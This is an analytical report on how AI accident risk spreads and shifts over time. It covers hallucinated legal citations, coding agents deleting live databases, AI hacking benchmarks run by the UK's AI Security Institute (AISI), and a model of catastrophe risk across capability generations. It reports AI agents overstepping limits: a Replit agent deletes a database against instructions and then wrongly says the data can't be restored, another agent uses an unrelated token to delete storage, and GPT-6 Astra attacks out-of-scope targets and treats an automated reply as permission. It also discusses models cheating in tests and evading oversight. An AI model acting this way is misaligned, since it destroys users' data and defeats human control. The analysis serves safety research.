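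Federal lawsuits filed without a lawyer nearly doubled after ChatGPT became popular, according to a study from MIT and the University of Southern California described in The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. One in five of the complaints contained AI-generated text.

*The New Pro Se* (2026) examined self-represented plaintiffs' complaints in civil rights and certain other federal cases. It estimated that 13.9% of those not written on a standard form were AI-drafted, after correcting for how often its method flagged complaints written before generative AI. The AI-drafted complaints came disproportionately from first-time filers. They also contained more citations, which gives an AI model more chances to invent one.

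Nobody can calculate a trustworthy accident rate for this group, because there is no reliable way to tell which complaints AI helped write. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a detector that flagged between 10% and 98% of the same California complaints, depending on its settings. After calibrating their method against filings known to contain invented citations, the Stanford researchers estimated that AI-assisted drafting had risen from near zero in 2022 to over a third of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County in 2026.

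Detectors can also miss reworded AI text. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites an experiment in which paraphrasing cut detection accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. So the 308 cases in 2025 and 405 in early 2026 could reflect a rising or a falling rate per AI-assisted filing.

### Why the numbers began to fall

Worldwide, the database recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. It had 117 for the fourth quarter by 23 November, a pace of about 200 for the whole quarter. The final count will probably be higher, because the database keeps gaining older cases. It now has about 944 cases from before 2026, more than the 912 it listed in total in January.

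AI use was probably still growing during this time. Hicks cites a summer 2026 survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use grew while cases fell, cases per user must have fallen. The rate of mistakes per use probably fell too, unless courts became much less likely to record them. If the downturn is real, it began nearly three years after *Mata*.

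According to Robert, Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. He considers hallucinations largely a technical issue, and thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered. If he is right, many users became safer without learning anything about the failure, because the products they already used improved. His explanation is an expert's judgement, though, and stricter courts may have helped. In May 2026, for example, Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules to require filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist.

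The evidence is mixed on whether newer models make fewer citation errors. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the models behind free ChatGPT and checked over 8,000 citations. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but the improvement didn't last, and GPT-5.1 hallucinated at a rate of 6.57%. If each citation independently has that chance of being wrong, a brief with 20 citations has a 74% chance of containing at least one error. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones that take longer to check.

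Later models seem to be better, at least with academic references. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported in Nature, of 50 published quirks of language models. The researchers repeated the original prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026, and the newest ones almost never cited academic sources that don't exist.

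Nearly half of the 50 quirks had mostly disappeared, on average about 16 months after somebody first described them. That delay is more than twice AISI's longest estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking. A later developer could therefore release a model while many known flaws were still common. The comparison is only suggestive, because the analysis is not peer-reviewed and most of the quirks are unrelated to catastrophic accidents.

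Scientific papers provide another count of fake references, one that doesn't depend on judges noticing them. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found a sharp rise in nonexistent references after AI use became widespread. A conservative estimate for 2025 alone is 146,932. They were especially common in fields that adopted AI quickly, and among small teams and early-career researchers. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them.

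Total accidents can therefore rise while the rate per use falls. UA.News quotes Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher, as saying that fabricated references have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones. A safer new model doesn't help someone who is still using an old one. Publicity may still have prevented some fabricated references, even though the total has grown.

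### Checking by default

AI can already do much of the checking that newcomers skip. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and asked models to find them. With access to legal databases and web search, GPT-5 found every citation to a case that didn't exist and 97.1% of citations that gave a real case the wrong name. It found only 18.2% of incorrect page references, because free databases often leave out the official page numbers.

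Free tools can also check citations against court records, and Hicks describes some from the non-profit Free Law Project. But a litigant who doesn't know that AI invents cases has no reason to look for one. Liu and colleagues therefore want AI companies to build verification into their free chatbots and suggest that courts screen documents when people file them, either of which would reach people who have never heard of *Mata*.

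Automatic checks would not remove every kind of error. A real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to spot than an invented one, and GPT-5 missed 16% of such misrepresentations in the same test. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports a warning that the risks of using AI in litigation now extend beyond hallucinations. The number of invented cases could therefore fall while the number of mistakes that fewer people notice grows.

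### Agents that delete databases

A lawyer can check an AI-written brief before filing it, but a coding agent with enough access can act on its own mistake immediately.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose service writes and runs software. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission. It deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data.

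Software teams normally test changes on a separate copy so that a mistake can't damage the live database. Lemkin's project didn't have this separation. Afterwards Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was making the separation automatic and adding a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

In April 2026 a different agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to a public account by its founder, Jer Crane, the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to solve this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, and that volume held the live database.

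The agent had found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also let the agent delete storage. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the volume's backups too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest separate backup was three months old.

Railway later recovered the data. It also added a delay to deletions made through the interface the agent had used, as it already had for deletions made through its dashboard.

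Replit's new default would not have prevented the second accident, because PocketOS used other companies' products and already had the separate test environment that Lemkin lacked. It needed a token limited to its original purpose and a recent backup stored elsewhere, both standard precautions that long predate AI agents. Knowing that an agent had once deleted a live database was therefore not enough, because someone at PocketOS would also have had to work out how an agent could reach the company's own database.

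Two cases can't show whether such accidents are becoming more or less common per use. They are public because the owners described them, while an agent that works for months without deleting anything rarely makes the news. Companies that sell backup or security products benefit from high incident counts, so their totals are useful mainly for finding individual cases. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many agents have access to live data and how often they use it.

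The changes at Replit and Railway nevertheless help newcomers more than a warning would. A new Railway customer gets the delay even without having heard of PocketOS, but still has to decide which credentials to leave where an agent can find them.

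## What changes when the frontier keeps moving

The earlier calculations followed a single capability from its first appearance until it was old. Laboratories keep adding new capabilities, so the total risk from AI can grow even if the diffusion-lag argument is right about each one.

### Why the largest investors meet new dangers first

Heim and Pilz's access and performance effects come from a short formal model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. An investment of i dollars buys b computing operations, and b operations of training produce a model with performance p:

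b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h represents the price of hardware, and f_a represents the efficiency of training algorithms. Both improve over time, so a given level of performance gets cheaper and a given budget buys more performance. The biggest spender also benefits from these improvements, so it stays ahead and keeps discovering new capabilities first unless performance reaches a ceiling.

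The paper cites estimates that the computation per dollar from AI chips doubles about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given level of image recognition performance every nine months. Together, these rates make a fixed level of performance about 3.6 times cheaper each year. At that rate, an actor with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach the leader's current level in about 22 months, and one with a hundredth in about 43 months.

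Open-weight developers, some of them with large budgets, follow much faster than that, about four months behind in general ability. The simple model also assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that nobody can use a model they didn't train. The paper later relaxes all three assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending, from about $4.6 million on computation for GPT-3 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4, and they increasingly keep their best methods secret. Both changes lengthen the lag, while rented access, published weights and theft shorten it.

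The paper's list of dangerous capabilities includes evading human control, so its prediction about who will encounter them first covers accidents as well as misuse. The first developer to have such a capability may not notice it immediately, because new capabilities can appear abruptly even though a model's measured performance, such as its error on test data, tends to improve smoothly. Without rigorous testing, the developer might discover the capability only after many people have started using the model, when part of the diffusion lag has already passed without anyone learning anything.

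### Twenty generations in ten years

A capability generation is one step in what frontier systems can do. In the favourable version of the invented example, where each holder's hazard halves every four months and has no floor, one capability has a lifetime hazard L of 0.0216, which means a 2.1% chance of catastrophe.

Suppose that a new generation arrives every six months and repeats this pattern exactly. Ten years bring 20 generations, with a combined L of 20 × 0.0216, or 0.43. If their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.43), or about 35%. (About three percentage points of this come after the tenth year, while the newest generations are still ageing.)

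The combined hazard from any single capability would halve every year, but the total across all capabilities would not fall over the long run. After the first few years, the total would jump to about 5.1% a year whenever a new generation arrived, then fall to about 3.6% over the six months before the next one.

Now let the first holders' starting hazard change by a constant factor r from each generation to the next. The combined L becomes

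0.0216 × (1 + r + r² + … + r^19) = 0.0216 × (1 − r^20) / (1 − r)

| Starting hazard from one generation to the next | Starting hazard in the twentieth generation | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all later holders were perfectly safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 10% | 3.1% a year | 71% | 34% |
| Stays the same | 0.5% a year | 35% | 13% |
| Falls 10% | 0.07% a year | 17% | 6% |

The last column counts only the risk from the first three laboratories to hold each capability. If later holders were perfectly safe, the risk in the middle row would fall from 35% to 13%. But if the starting hazard rises by 10% with each new capability, those three laboratories alone produce a 34% risk, about as much as all holders together produce when the starting hazard stays level.

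Over longer periods, the total risk of catastrophe depends on whether first use becomes safer with each generation. If the starting hazard falls by 10% per generation, the total risk never exceeds about 19%, however many generations arrive. With a 20% fall, the limit is about 10%. If the starting hazard stays level or rises, and new generations never stop coming, catastrophe is eventually certain.

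### How fast new capabilities arrive

AISI measures AI progress in hacking by the length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI couldn't tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that in December AISI saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow.

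AISI calls such measurements inexact predictors of performance, because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and has little trouble with others that people find hard. The pace still affects the calculation above. If one doubling counts as a generation, which is an arbitrary choice, ten years contain 15 generations at the slower rate and about 25 at the faster one. If the starting hazard stays the same from one generation to the next, the chance of catastrophe is 28% in the first case and 42% in the second.

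Results on AISI's hardest test so far show how abruptly a capability can appear. The test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network that took five months to build. Unlike The Last Ones, it has fairly strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. An unrelated fault ended one other GPT-6 Astra run early. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

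Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* lists AISI's caveats about the results. The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public versions. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, real users or cloud services, one standard Windows protection was off, and the software lacked the latest patches. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. AISI still considers the results a lower bound because better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them.

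The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the network's design, also cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But it thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations' networks unaided.

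Irregular, the testing company involved in several of the 2026 breakouts, had reached a less alarming conclusion about GPT-6 Astra in September. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The results may differ because "hardened" meant different things in the two tests, or because AISI's configuration mistake gave the models a head start.

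The first limited release of GPT-6 Astra came about ten weeks after that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A company could have spent those weeks studying how its GPT-5.6 Sol agents failed, but that model couldn't complete Zero Energy. Some of what the company learned would apply to GPT-6 Astra, but it could not have observed what an agent able to complete Zero Energy does when a task goes wrong.

### Late adopters who buy the newest model

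A county hospital that first uses AI agents in December 2026 is a late adopter, but the model it rents may well be only weeks old. OpenAI released three successive top models in under five months. It released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small number of companies on 26 June, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol With Restricted Access and Stronger Cyber Safeguards* (2026). GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* dates GPT-6.2 Astra to mid-November.

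The hospital has little reason to choose an older model. The newest can even be cheaper to use. On Zero Energy, for example, a typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Providers also eventually withdraw old models, so a customer that has learned how one behaves may have to start again with its successor. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can keep it for as long as they like and benefit from years of other people's experience with that exact model, although their copy also keeps its flaws.

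Customers may start using a model before independent findings about it are public. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November and published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI had also found that the model sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment, but it published that finding on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model.

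Renters do get some lag, because the laboratory holds the model before releasing it. OpenAI announced in early August that it was delaying Astra, which gave it nearly four more weeks to test the model and add protections. A hospital that rents the model gets those protections, but it can't learn from other hospitals' experience because they all start using the model at about the same time.

In the invented example, only three laboratories hold a capability on its first day. If 3,000 customers also started using it that day, each with a hundredth of a laboratory's accident risk, together they would add ten times as much risk as the three laboratories.

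### Whether lessons carry over to the next generation

Whoever is first to run a new generation of AI also has the first accidents with it. The test breakouts of 2026 were accidents of this kind. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed another break-in, in which an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal and opened files that weren't public.

AISI has compared three successive OpenAI models on a closely related failure. It gave them a security task in a simulation and counted how often they completed a supply-chain attack on software outside that task. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. GPT-5.5 never completed one, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The programs that normally block such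 activity were off.

GPT-6 Astra still did it occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

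Newer models may be more willing to exceed their instructions, or they may only be better at finishing an attack once they start one. Either would raise the starting hazard. But this evidence covers only three models from one company, and they may have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation. AISI also found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated in hacking tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI thinks the way developers train a model has a substantial effect. If so, a rising hazard isn't inevitable.

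One reply to the moving-frontier objection is that lessons and tools carry over, so each generation starts out safer than the last. Some evidence supports this. AISI drew on earlier incidents to assess GPT-6 Astra and discovered the attacks before the model's public release. OpenAI tries jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing on new models to check that they no longer work. It also lists, among its precautions for GPT-6 Astra, an alignment evaluation that can block a model before anyone inside the company uses it, which is especially relevant here because the company is the model's first holder.

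Safeguards against misuse have also improved across several generations. In Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI's testers report that they once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on any topic, and later needed several hours. They still bypassed every system they tested.

The reply succeeds only if failures in new models have mostly old causes and safety improves faster than the models become more dangerous. At the rate assumed in *Agreements Have a Clock*, six months of safety research multiplies the hazard by 0.6. If a new generation arrived every six months, the starting hazard would fall only if each generation would be less than 1.67 times as dangerous as the last without that research. Nobody has measured how much the research reduces the hazard or how much more dangerous each generation would be without it. AISI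 considers detecting failures that no earlier model has shown to be an urgent and unsolved technical problem.

### Using stronger systems to contain weaker ones

Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest that a laboratory that stays ahead could use its strongest model to protect everyone else from accidents and misuse involving weaker models. For example, an advanced model could find security flaws before a weaker model exploits them. Even a laboratory whose lead in quality had almost disappeared could run many more copies of its model, or run them faster. Toner thinks this approach can work to some extent in some cases, but she treats it as one way to use the adaptation buffer rather than a reason to try to stop capabilities from spreading.

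Containment requires that defenders who are only moderately ahead can still mount a defence, and whether they can varies by field. Pilz, Heim and Brown doubt it for biology, where even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A hacking agent that escapes control is in principle easier to contain, because defenders can fix software flaws in advance.

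Organisations at risk also need to get the stronger model while it is still stronger. In August 2026, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that was more permissive about security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Many defenders had complained that frontier models refused their requests. The release was a measure against misuse, and it gave outside defenders the older model while OpenAI was still holding back the newer one, Astra.

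Organisations may have little time to prepare. The NCSC expects open-weight models with hacking ability comparable to Astra's during 2027. It advises organisations to fix flaws in exposed systems within hours. Moody's found that three months is typical. Using a model to find flaws faster won't by itself reduce the time it takes to fix them to hours.

Defenders would also have to trust the stronger model. A model that guards a hospital's network needs wide access to that network, so its failures could do a lot of damage. GPT-6 Astra was the most capable of the three OpenAI models in AISI's simulation and also the most likely to attack targets outside its task.

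Even if stronger models perfectly contained weaker ones, nobody would have a stronger model to watch the frontier model. The last column of the table covers this case in the invented example, with a 13% chance of catastrophe over 20 generations if the starting hazard stays level. The first holder has to rely on isolation, monitoring and the model's own behaviour. AISI thinks isolation and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

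### If small developers catch up

New generations might also bring smaller and smaller advances. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, argues that models trained on small, fixed budgets will eventually come close to the most expensive models (summarised in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *AI*, 2026).

The argument rests on scaling laws, which relate training computation to a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. In a simple version,

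loss = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is effective computation, E is the loss that no amount of training can remove, and A and α are positive constants. The gap between the low-budget model and the top model is then

A × (C_low^(−α) − C_top^(−α))

Better hardware and algorithms raise the small developer's effective compute, C_low, every year even if its budget never grows. The part of each developer's loss that depends on compute therefore shrinks towards zero, and so does the gap between the two. In the MIT researchers' main scenario, both developers start by spending $1,000, and the top developer then increases its budget 3.6-fold each year. The gap in loss widens at first and then narrows.

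A small developer can get closer to the top developer in loss while falling further behind in time. Suppose that better algorithms double effective computation every eight months and better hardware doubles it every two years. A fixed budget would then buy four times as much effective computation each year as the year before. After five years, the top developer would be spending about 600 times as much as the small one, and the small one would need more than four and a half more years to match that year's top model.

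If loss were a good measure of danger, this would fit the diffusion-lag argument very well, because the frontier would produce few new hazards and small developers would reach each capability years after the leaders. The MIT brief similarly argues that large companies can use their experience with powerful models to design safety procedures before such models are widespread.

But the reply holds only if returns diminish for dangerous abilities, and a small improvement in loss can sometimes produce a new one. The researchers themselves say that small advantages can matter a great deal in adversarial settings, where systems compete directly, and they are unsure whether their model holds for new training paradigms or for AI that learns from synthetic data. Hacking is an adversarial setting, and AISI has seen no slowdown in AI's hacking abilities. Recent gains in hacking may also have come partly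 from new training methods, in which case diminishing returns to scale alone wouldn't prevent further gains.

Even if convergence happened, its effects on accidents would be mixed. If no new generation arrived after the tenth, the total risk in the invented example would stop at about 19% instead of continuing to climb. But many more developers would be working close to the frontier, including small groups not covered by rules written for the largest companies. No better capabilities would replace the existing ones, so any hazard floor would keep adding to the risk.
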